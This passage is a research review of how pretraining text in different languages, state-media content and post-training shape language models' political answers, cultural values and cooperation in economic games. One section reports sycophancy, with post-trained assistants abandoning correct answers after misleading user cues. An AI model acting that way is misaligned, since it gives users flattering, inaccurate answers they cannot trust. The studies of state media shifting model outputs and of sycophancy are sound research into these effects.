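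According to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, only about 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked those sites would still keep most of this text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media in pretraining corpora from 136 countries, not just China, and in 114 languages.

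Companies rarely publish the corpora of their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested what those models had memorised. They chose 2,000 distinctive phrases, half from state media and half from general Chinese web text, and gave the models the first half of each. The models completed 3 to 10 percent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general ones. *Memorization Evidence* counted an ending as correct if it differed from the original by less than about 40 percent of its characters. A model could probably complete some official slogans without having been trained on them, because the slogans follow set formulas. The test is fair evidence that the models were trained on state media, but it doesn't show that this training changed their answers.

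Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete far more of the phrases. Part of this increase may come from changes to the test. The newer models were instructed to continue the text without comment, and their replies could be four times as long, which gave the scoring program more text to search for a match.

### Extra pretraining on state media

To see whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on one of three sets of Chinese documents: state-scripted news, other news from state-controlled media, or general web text from CulturaX. They then asked the model about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a baseline model that had instruction fine-tuning but no extra pretraining, and judged which was more favorable to the government. If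 the extra text made no difference, GPT-4o would pick the retrained model's answer about half the time.

The model won nearly 80 percent of them in Chinese after extra pretraining on only 6,400 documents of scripted news. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* gives an example. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the model said yes before the extra pretraining. Afterward, it answered that China is "a democratic country".

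*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that all three sets of documents made the answers more favorable. Scripted news had the largest effect and general web text the smallest. Since all three sets were in Chinese, the differences in effect must come from their content.

The general text had the smallest effect, but that effect is the most relevant to the prompt-language version of the claim because nobody had selected the text for its politics. However, the general text also contains state media. If 1.64 percent of it overlapped with state articles, as in CulturaX as a whole, that would be about 105 of the first 6,400 documents. Training on a fourth set with those documents removed would show whether ordinary Chinese writing has any effect.

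The 80 percent figure measures how often the answers became more favorable, not by how much, so a slight but consistent change could produce it. The researchers also caution that the experiment exaggerates the effect the same documents would have in normal pretraining, because recent training text influences a model more. If the documents averaged 1,000 tokens, 6,400 of them would equal about 0.0003 percent of the 2 trillion tokens in Llama 2's original pretraining, and they would presumably have had much less effect if scattered through that corpus. The original pretraining also included very little Chinese, which probably made Llama 2's Chinese answers easier to change.

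The extra text had a stronger effect in Chinese than in English, but it also affected other languages. Among those, the effect was largest in languages with similar writing systems, such as Japanese, and the researchers point to the tokens they share with Chinese. The result is mixed for the claim, since only answers in Chinese would change under a strict prompt-language version, and answers in all languages would change equally under a strict whole-model version. If shared characters explain this pattern, Chinese text could influence answers in Japanese more than in Vietnamese, which uses the Latin alphabet, regardless of cultural similarity.

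### The same political question in two languages

Waight and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Nine annotators compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which language had prompted each answer. On questions about China, they rated the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favorable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. On other questions, the ratings did not differ between the two languages, so the model was not more positive about everything in Chinese. The researchers found similar results with questions from real users, and with questions about Russia and North Korea.

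The last of the six studies covers 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their national language. In countries where the press was less free, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language than in English. In a later repetition with current models and 38 countries, Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this difference. The comparison can't establish a cause, because countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. Some of their languages, such as Turkmen, also have little text online, and a model that is weak in a language may give blander, less critical answers.

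*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all 11 models took positions more favorable to China in Mandarin than in English, wherever they were built. The developer still matters, since Messing found that, of nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China in both languages.

Text that many developers train on can evidently push all their models in the same direction, even after different kinds of post-training. This makes it more informative that the models in the 2026 games of Huynh and colleagues were not all most cooperative in the same language.

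### From politics to social norms

The political experiments support one general assumption behind the claim, which is that text in one language can change a model's answers in that language more than in others. However, several features of these experiments limit how well their results apply to cooperation.

Waight and colleagues chose the added text for its content, then asked the model about the same subject. State-scripted news also repeats a single position in nearly the same words, while ordinary writing about neighbours and shared costs contains many positions, often in the same forum thread. A model trained on ordinary writing therefore learns a mixture whose average may differ little between languages. The study also measured what the model said about a government, but a model that praises Chinese institutions in Chinese won't necessarily contribute more to a public goods game in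 that language.

Powdthavee's study of moral dilemmas is closer to social norms, and it found that models' moral judgments correlated only weakly, and not significantly, with institutional conditions such as press freedom. With only nine languages, the study can't rule out a moderate effect. Still, the contrast with the correlation of −0.89 suggests that changing what models say about a government doesn't necessarily change their moral judgments.

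Researchers could easily adapt this method by replacing the scripted news with forum posts in which people pay their share of a common cost, and using posts in which people refuse as a comparison. They could add either set to the training text in Chinese or in English, then have the model play a public goods game in both languages. This would test whether text can shift cooperation and how far the effect spreads between languages, but not whether the Chinese text that developers use contains more posts in which people pay their share.

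### Earlier experiments on values

An older experiment varied the language of the added text while keeping its meaning fixed. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) trained mT5, a small multilingual model, on 2,000 or 10,000 extra sentences in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. The sentences came from translations of Wikipedia articles, the Bible and the Quran. They called this fine-tuning, but the model's task was the same as in pretraining: filling in missing pieces of text. Before and after this training, the model answered 237 survey questions in 13 languages, such as whether it is important to do interesting work, by choosing between two answers.

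The extra training changed between 7 and 43 percent of the answers, depending on the text and the test language. But the same answers tended to change whichever language the added text was in. On average, only 14 percent of the changes were unique to one of the four languages. If each language had independently changed a quarter of the answers, more than 40 percent of the changes would have been unique to one language. Choenni and colleagues concluded that the amount of text affected the number of changes much more than its language or source did.

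The language of the added text sometimes affected the direction in which answers changed. With Bible text, Farsi moved the answers in many test languages in a different direction from the other three languages. Some of the changes may have been a general disturbance that any further training would cause, because in a separate test with English news, Reuters articles tended to change more answers than New Yorker or Fox News articles.

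This is evidence against the idea that a language carries norms regardless of the text's content. It is much weaker evidence against the prompt-language version, which depends on speakers of different languages writing different things. Korean and Russian Bibles have the same content, so using translations removed most of those differences.

In *CDEval*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) compared the chat version of Llama 2 with Chinese-Alpaca-2, using 2,953 questions that GPT-4 had written about cultural values. Chinese-Alpaca-2's developers had started from the Llama 2 base model, continued its pretraining on 120 gigabytes of original Chinese text and then fine-tuned it on 5 million Chinese instructions. The two models scored similarly on two of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions and differently on the other four, but the Chinese version did not cross the midpoint to the opposite side on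 any of them. The largest difference was in indulgence versus restraint, not individualism versus collectivism.

Wang and colleagues suspect that moving a model toward a culture takes a lot of text specifically about that culture. But their comparison can't separate the possible causes, because Chinese-Alpaca-2 had both extra pretraining and different post-training, and it seems to have answered in Chinese while Llama 2 answered in English. Together, these three changes produced only modest differences, which is some evidence that none of them has a very large effect, unless they worked in opposite directions.

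Kim and Baek (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology*, are more optimistic about multilingual text. They compared released models' answers to 209 survey questions with those of people in 55 countries. Most models matched people in Western countries better than people elsewhere. Yi, trained on large amounts of both English and Chinese, matched people in non-Western countries much better than most other open models did. Llama 3, whose training text was over 5 percent non-English, matched people in Asian countries better than the Llama 2 base models did.

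The language mix is only one possible reason. Llama 3 was also trained on far more text than Llama 2, 15 trillion tokens compared with 2 trillion. Kim and Baek found that larger models and models with chat training also matched people better. Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model whose training included synthetic text, beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The prompts also named the country, so they partly tested a model's knowledge of that country's people.

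*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), however, found no convincing evidence that multilingual models capture differences in moral judgment between cultures better than monolingual ones. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) also found that a small Yi model landed at almost the same point on a map of cultural values as the average of several GPT models from an earlier study.

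Nguyen and Ahmad also show why studies like these may disagree. They asked 12 models ten survey questions, with 30 wordings of the instructions. For 42 percent of the usable model-question pairs, rewording and random variation changed the answer by more than the typical difference between models. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model on the map by about the distance between some countries. An effect of training text would have to be larger than this variation to show up in a comparison of a few released models.

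### Tracing moral answers to documents

Researchers can also work backwards from an answer to the training text with OLMo 2, an open model whose training data anyone can search. A tool called OLMoTrace searches that data for passages with the same wording as a response. *One Model, Many Morals* used it on 26,382 English answers to moral questions and about 7,000 answers in other languages.

Only about 3 percent of the tokens in the English answers belonged to passages that matched training text, so the model was not reciting moral judgments from memory. For English answers, 96.4 percent of the documents found came from pretraining and 2.8 percent from post-training. The documents were mostly in the language of the answer: 97 percent for English, 89 percent for Chinese and 85 percent for Spanish. The documents found for Chinese, Hindi and Russian answers also came mainly from the matching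 cultural region. However, most of the ten pages found most often for Arabic and Hindi answers were in English.

The search method largely explains why each language seems to draw on its own texts, so this result is only weak support for the prompt-language version. A search for exact wording will rarely connect a Chinese sentence to an English source, even if the model learned the idea from English. Pretraining's large share is also unsurprising, because it supplies most of the text searched.

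As *One Model, Many Morals* cautions, a match does not show that a document caused an answer. A phrase about weighing everyone's interests may appear in thousands of documents, and the model might have written it even if any one of them had been missing. The text that did shape a judgment could use entirely different words. In OLMo 2's answers, most matches were in the intermediate reasoning and few in the final decision, and right and wrong answers overlapped with the training data to nearly the same degree. To find out whether a set of documents affects a model's answers, researchers would have to remove the set, train the model again and see whether the answers change.

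### Models trained from scratch

No one seems to have trained otherwise identical models from scratch on different languages, tested them on games or value questionnaires, and published the results. Mukherjee and colleagues came close with their 40 small models but did not test what the models wrote.

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, compared existing models that different teams had trained on English, German, Czech, Arabic or Chinese. They used the models' internal representations of questions such as "Should I smile?" to place actions on a scale from bad to good. The single-language models largely agreed, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 between languages. German and Chinese scores correlated more strongly with English scores in a single multilingual model (0.95 and 0.94) than in the single-language models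 (0.89 and 0.91). Hämmerl and colleagues suggest this may be interference from English, as the whole-model version would predict.

The difference is small, and the high agreement may be partly artificial because the researchers tuned every model on translations of the same English dataset before comparing them. Without that tuning, the scores of most of the separate models had little relation to people's judgments. The models had also learned from different amounts of text. Agreement that killing is bad and smiling is good is also weak evidence about cooperation.

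A proper experiment would start with English and Chinese documents by native writers, with the same proportions of news, fiction, advice and forum posts in each language. The researchers would also match the documents by topic, but not by how the people in them behave, since that would remove the norms they want to test. They would then build two corpora with equal numbers of tokens, one 90 percent English and 10 percent Chinese, and the other the reverse. Each corpus needs some text in the second language so that every model can play the games in both languages.

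These two corpora differ in their writers as well as their languages. To separate these effects, the researchers would make a second pair by translating every document into the other language. The mostly English corpus in this pair would consist mainly of text by Chinese writers. Translation leaves traces, so they should also translate the first pair's documents into the other language and back. They should repeat one comparison with equal numbers of documents, because the same document can take more tokens in one language than in the other.

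The experiment also needs to vary the amount of economics text separately. Each of the four corpora would be built twice, once without any economics or game theory and once with such texts making up, say, 1 percent of the tokens in each language. In the corpora without them, other text of the same length would take their place. The table shows what each version of the claim predicts, assuming that the norms come from the writers.

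| Comparison | Whole-model | Prompt-language | Subject-matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly English and mostly Chinese corpus, same prompt language | Less cooperation with the English corpus | Little difference | No difference if economics is equal |
| English and Chinese prompts, same model | No difference | Less cooperation in English | No difference if economics is equal |
| Both comparisons after translation | First difference reverses | Second difference reverses | Still no difference |
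| With and without economics texts | Little difference | Little difference | Less cooperation with them, mainly in payoff tables |

If the differences did not reverse after translation, the language itself would be the more likely cause, whoever wrote the text.

The researchers should test the base models so that post-training doesn't affect the results. Small base models follow instructions poorly, so the test would give them the beginning of a story about a shared well and compare the probabilities they assign to an ending in which the narrator pays and one in which the narrator doesn't. A second test would present the same choice as a payoff table and include questions to check that the models can read it.

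Training on eight corpora with five random starts each would produce 40 models. The number of models matters more than the number of decisions, because thousands of answers from one model all come from a single training run. If models with different random starts typically vary by 5 percentage points, comparing the 20 mostly English models with the 20 mostly Chinese ones would usually detect a gap of about 4.5 points.

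Training the models, each with a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of text, would take roughly 17,000 hours on a fast graphics processor. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $33,000, plus translation. Takase and Honda found that continuing the pretraining of an existing model was only about as cost-efficient as training from scratch for improving a model's understanding of Japanese culture. Continued pretraining would also keep the original English text in the model's training data and give the newest documents too much weight, as in the experiment with Llama 2.

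## Separating pretraining from post-training

Almost every model in the games so far differs from the others in both its pretraining corpus and its post-training recipe, so when GPT and Qwen play differently, either could be the cause. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because the data fit several explanations equally well. More games would measure the gap between two models more precisely without showing where it comes from. Waight and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the training text of a single model, but they measured political answers, not cooperation.

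### A two-by-two example

Suppose a researcher has two base models, one pretrained mostly on English text and the other mostly on Chinese, and two post-training datasets, one made by an English-speaking team and the other by a Chinese-speaking team. Training each base model separately on each dataset produces four assistants. These are invented cooperation rates for the four assistants in the same game.

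| Base model | English-made post-training | Chinese-made post-training |
|---|---|---|
| English-heavy | 40% | 60% |
| Chinese-heavy | 45% | 65% |

In the full table, switching to the Chinese-heavy base model adds only 5 points, and switching to Chinese-made post-training adds 20. Companies would normally release only the assistants at the top left and bottom right, so outsiders would see only the rates of 40 and 65 percent. A supporter of the whole-model version might then attribute all 25 points of the difference to the corpus.

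This split works because the two effects add together. Suppose instead that the English-heavy base model with Chinese-made post-training cooperates 45 percent of the time, and the other three rates stay the same. Chinese-made post-training then adds 5 points to the English-heavy model's rate and 20 to the Chinese-heavy model's, perhaps because it brings out norms that only the Chinese-heavy model has learned. A researcher who switches the base model first credits 5 points to the corpus and 20 to post-training, while one who switches the post-training first gets the reverse. Fifteen of the 25 points appear only when both are switched, so the corpus has no definite share of the increase.

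The effects of pretraining and post-training can also cancel out. If a Chinese-heavy corpus raised cooperation by 15 points and Chinese-made post-training lowered it by 15, the released Chinese and American assistants would cooperate equally often. The lack of a clear difference between Chinese and American models therefore doesn't prove that their corpora have no effect.

Filling in the whole table takes many training runs. If assistants that differ only in their random seed vary by about 5 points, detecting a 5-point effect of the base model takes about 8 runs per cell, or 32 in total. Detecting a 5-point interaction takes about four times as many runs, because an interaction is a difference between two differences.

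### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) filled in such a table for real models in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, but measured cognitive biases instead of cooperation. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational choice, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent mortality rate. They fine-tuned two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two datasets: Tulu-2, which consists of conversations with an assistant, and Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They ran each combination with three random seeds, producing 12 models.

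For each of 32 biases, Itzhak and colleagues compared a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one designed to trigger the bias. To test anchoring, for example, they asked the model how much to allocate to some purpose, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74 percent. They scored the difference from −1 to 1. They then checked whether scores were more similar among models with the same base or among models with the same fine-tuning data.

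| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when each group is tight and the groups are far apart. Only the grouping by base model was significantly better than chance. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

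The base model mattered more than the fine-tuning data, but neither accounted for most of the variation. Models with the same base were only about 11 percent closer to each other than to models with the other base. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so their corpora may not explain all the difference.

The fine-tuning method, LoRA, may also have favored the base model because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The Llama 2 and Mistral models partly address this concern, since their developers had retrained all the weights. But the main experiment did not include preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, which can have large effects. Affonso cites earlier work in which training on human feedback raised a model's bias towards inaction to 45 percentage points, compared with 5 in people.

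### Freedom and love

Evidence from reward models bears more directly on individualism and collectivism. A reward model scores an assistant's answers during reinforcement learning, and developers usually make one by training a language model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten reward models built on Llama or Gemma, recording the score each model gave to every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

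In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same judgements. More generally, Llama-based reward models in the new study favored words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based ones favored words about relationships, such as "friends". The base versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 already differed in this way.

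Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Reducing it substantially took about 100,000 judgements. Reward models built on Qwen favored relationship words even more than the Gemma-based ones, and 100,000 judgements did not close that gap.

This order seems to fit the claim, because Takase and Honda estimate that Qwen's training text contains far more Chinese than Llama's or Gemma's. But three model families would fall into this order by chance one time in six. Llama and Gemma also clearly differ in their word preferences, even though their shares of Chinese are almost the same. If the share of English were the cause, Gemma should favor relationship words the most, since its estimated share is the lowest. Preferring the word "Love" is also very different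 from contributing to a public goods game.

### How fine-tuning can set a model's values

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the idea that values come from pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, testing them repeatedly during the process with 550 questions on 11 topics. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral.

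Fine-tuning a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. The share came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The models seem to have copied the stances in their fine-tuning examples, since about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

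Preference optimisation generally changed the answers less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the popular datasets, in which the better and worse answers usually take nearly the same stance and differ mainly in style. They call the changes minimal, but one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca had raised them on immigration. When they created pairs of answers with opposite stances, direct preference optimisation, a common method, raised supportive answers on immigration by 53 points.

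These findings can be consistent with those of Itzhak and colleagues because Bhatia and colleagues measured changes within a model, while Itzhak and colleagues measured differences between models. Suppose two base models cooperate 40 and 50 percent of the time, and the same fine-tuning adds 30 points to both. Fine-tuning then explains most of the change in each model, but the 10-point difference between the assistants comes entirely from the base models. Differences between models are closer to what the claim about English concerns.

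The traits also differed. Conversations with GPT-3.5 contain many neutral answers for a model to copy, but probably few examples that teach it how to respond to an anchor. A tendency from pretraining is more likely to survive if post-training rarely addresses it. Fine-tuning data probably contains few social dilemmas, so pretraining could influence how a model plays them. But general habits from post-training, such as trying to please everyone, could still affect its moves.

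### Why strong post-training can hide the corpus

Reinforcement learning usually penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point. Christian and colleagues give the ideal result of this kind of training, which for a model choosing between moves is

$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{move}) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{base}}(\text{move}) \times e^{\beta \times \text{reward}(\text{move})}$$

Here β sets the strength of the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward multiplies the odds of cooperating by the same factor whatever the starting odds. The table applies this to the base models that cooperate 40 and 50 percent of the time.

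| Factor applied to the odds | English-heavy model | Chinese-heavy model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no post-training) | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 8 |
| 20 | 93% | 95% | 2 |

The Chinese-heavy model's odds of cooperating are 1.5 times as high as the English-heavy model's in every row, but the gap in percentage points almost disappears as both models approach 100 percent. An experiment in which every assistant nearly always cooperates, or nearly always defects, can therefore miss a real effect of the corpus. Choosing payoffs that produce cooperation rates nearer 50 percent would make the effect easier to detect.

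Real training only approximates this formula, and the reward may differ between the two models. If a developer builds the reward model from its own base model, the same preferences may enter twice, once in the starting probabilities and once in the reward.

### Moral concepts and learned habits

Base models distinguish moral concepts before any post-training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied seven base models and the assistants made from them. It used short scenarios to find a separate direction in each model's hidden states for each of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It then tested whether these directions could pick out Reddit posts that people had labeled with the same concerns.

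The directions worked for all five concerns in all seven base models, although the separation was sometimes weak. Post-training strengthened care in one Llama model and sanctity in a Mistral model, but weakened all five concerns in a Qwen model. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training rewires moral structure but does not create it. However, the directions do not show which concerns a base model favors, because a model needs the concept of loyalty to write about a traitor as much as to write about a faithful friend.

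Some other traits come mostly from post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted how often models abandoned a correct answer after a misleading cue, such as a user suggesting the wrong option. The base version of Llama 3.1 did this 11 times, and the post-trained assistant did it about 5,950 times. In four of the five model families, the base model's count was less than 4 percent of the assistant's. The exception was Qwen 2.5, whose base model abandoned correct answers more often than its assistant.

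A model's cooperation may depend on traits from both pretraining and post-training. The model could learn from its pretraining text what neighbours owe each other, and from post-training to be agreeable. In a game where agreeing with the partner also means cooperating, agreeableness could produce most of the cooperation in every language.

### Base models and assistants in games

A base model and the assistant made from it share a pretraining corpus, so any difference in how they play must come from post-training or from how the experimenter prompts each model. *Coopshift* (2026) makes this comparison in seven families of open models, each at three stages: the base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. All 21 models play the same 84 versions of seven games, and the paper compares stages within each family before averaging.

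This design isolates the effect of post-training but not that of the pretraining corpus. A study of the corpus would have to compare the base models with one another. Three of the families start from base models by Chinese developers, but one, DeepSeekMath, specialises in mathematics, so the base models differ in more than their share of Chinese text.

The order of the post-training stages may matter too. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences of fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Training the models on data balanced between two groups' values before the final stage leaves most of them with no strong preference for either group's values. If a little balanced training can have this effect, a value learned in pretraining may not show up in the assistant's answers.

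Base models are also better than assistants at predicting what people do in repeated games. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares base and assistant versions from 23 model families on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The base models were the better predictors 9.7 times as often as the assistants. Post-training therefore seems to move models away from the human behavior recorded in their training text and towards ideas of how people ought to behave. Researchers who want to know which norms a corpus contains should test base models where they can. But the comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the base models continued plain text while the assistants received a chat prompt.

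In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) examined the internals of models playing a prisoner's dilemma and varied how they presented the game. The table gives the first player's cooperation rate in percent.

| Presentation | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game, with options "Cooperate" and "Defect" | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
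| Unnamed game, same options and payoffs | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unnamed game, with options "Circle" and "Square" and rescaled payoffs | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The smallest model's behavior fits the subject-matter version of the claim. It defected almost every time when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperated about half the time without the name. The larger models always cooperated when the options were labeled "Cooperate" and "Defect", but no longer cooperated reliably when the labels were neutral. They also usually defected in six other dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels. Their cooperation in the named game was therefore mostly a response to the prompt's wording.

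If a researcher translates "Cooperate" and "Defect" into several languages, a difference between languages could come from the tone of those two words. FAIRGAME avoids this by labeling the options A and B.

All the models in the table are assistants, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined the base version of Llama 3 8B, which leaned more towards cooperation than the assistant did. They conclude that the tendency to cooperate exists before instruction tuning, which changes its strength. In the assistant, the logit lens showed the probability of cooperating rising to 95 percent near the end of the network, before the final layer cut it to 39 percent. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and post-training could have had the opposite effect in the larger ones.

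### Reasoning and defection

Developers now train many models to reason at length before answering. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares such models with counterparts that answer directly, using 100 one-round games per model. The table gives cooperation in percent, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Models | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
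|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 and 16 | 96 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 and 3 | 100 and 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 and 0 | 23 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 and 96 | 99 and 93 |

For GPT and Gemini, cooperation fell by 76 to 98 percentage points, compared with cultural differences of about 10 to 15 points in some of the human experiments. If the models in each pair learned from roughly the same corpus, as seems likely, its mix of languages cannot explain the fall. However, Claude barely changed, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning.

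Part of the effect comes from reasoning during the game rather than additional training. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o work through a public goods decision in 15 steps, its cooperation rate fell from 96 to 33 percent, with no change to the model. In one five-step trial, GPT-4o planned its own steps, and the last was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Pretraining still matters here, because post-training can teach a model to reason while the arguments it uses come from its pretraining text, including game theory textbooks.

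In newer models, switching off reasoning does not restore cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In one-round games, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and both the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Gemini 3 Flash defected consistently, usually every time. Only the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, though in the public goods game it kept its money about 80 percent of the time.

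Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models, including those that answer directly, on reasoning written by earlier models. If so, the models that answer directly could have learned habits of reasoning without writing out any reasoning themselves. The experiment cannot confirm this because the older and newer models differ in many other ways.

The prompts also told every model to maximise its own points, so the results reflect obedience and competence at least as much as norms. The same models cooperated much more when cooperation could benefit them. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from universal cooperation, they averaged 0.07 in the one-round games, 0.59 when they met the same partner repeatedly and 0.80 when they could sign contracts to pay each other for particular moves. This pattern could come from models with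 fixed selfish norms or from models that simply try to do what the prompt asks.

### Who writes and judges the post-training data

Jeripity Venkata suggested that models give individualist advice partly because the people who rate answers come mostly from individualist societies. This explanation works only if raters choose between answers that differ in values. Bhatia and colleagues found that popular preference datasets contain few such choices, so a rater from Vietnam and one from the United States might often pick the same answer because it is clearer or more polite.

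Many widely used datasets also use one model to write the answers and a ready-made reward model to score them. These datasets have no human raters whose nationality could matter, but the reward model's preferences could, and Christian and colleagues traced some reward-model preferences to pretraining. To better test the raters' influence, researchers could start with pairs of answers that disagree about sharing or loyalty, ask people in several countries to choose between them, and train a separate reward model on each country's choices. Finding such people is possible, since PRISM, the dataset from which Bhatia and colleagues took their questions, contains prompts from people in 75 countries.

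Data written by models also mixes one developer's post-training with another's. A Chinese company that fine-tunes a model on WildChat trains it on answers from GPT-3.5, an American assistant. In the two-by-two example, suppose an English-trained assistant wrote half of the Chinese-made post-training data. If that halved the effect, Chinese-made post-training would add 10 points instead of 20, and the released assistants would differ by 15 points instead of 25. An outsider might take the smaller gap as evidence that the corpora were similar.

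Pretraining data has also come to include text like that used in post-training, which makes the two stages harder to separate. Gupta and colleagues point out that Alibaba used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data for Qwen 2.5 and to write some of it. They suggest that this may be why the Qwen 2.5 base model, unlike the others, so often followed misleading cues. The pretraining mixture of A.X K2 included instruction-style examples. People also post assistants' answers online, where web crawls collect them.

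A modern base model may therefore already have some of the behavior that developers normally add in post-training. In an experiment that swaps fine-tuning data, this behavior would look like an effect of pretraining, even though it came from an earlier model's post-training. This is less of a concern for T5, one of the two base models that Itzhak and colleagues used, because it dates from 2020. For a new experiment, the simplest safeguard is to pretrain only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because few assistant answers were online before then.
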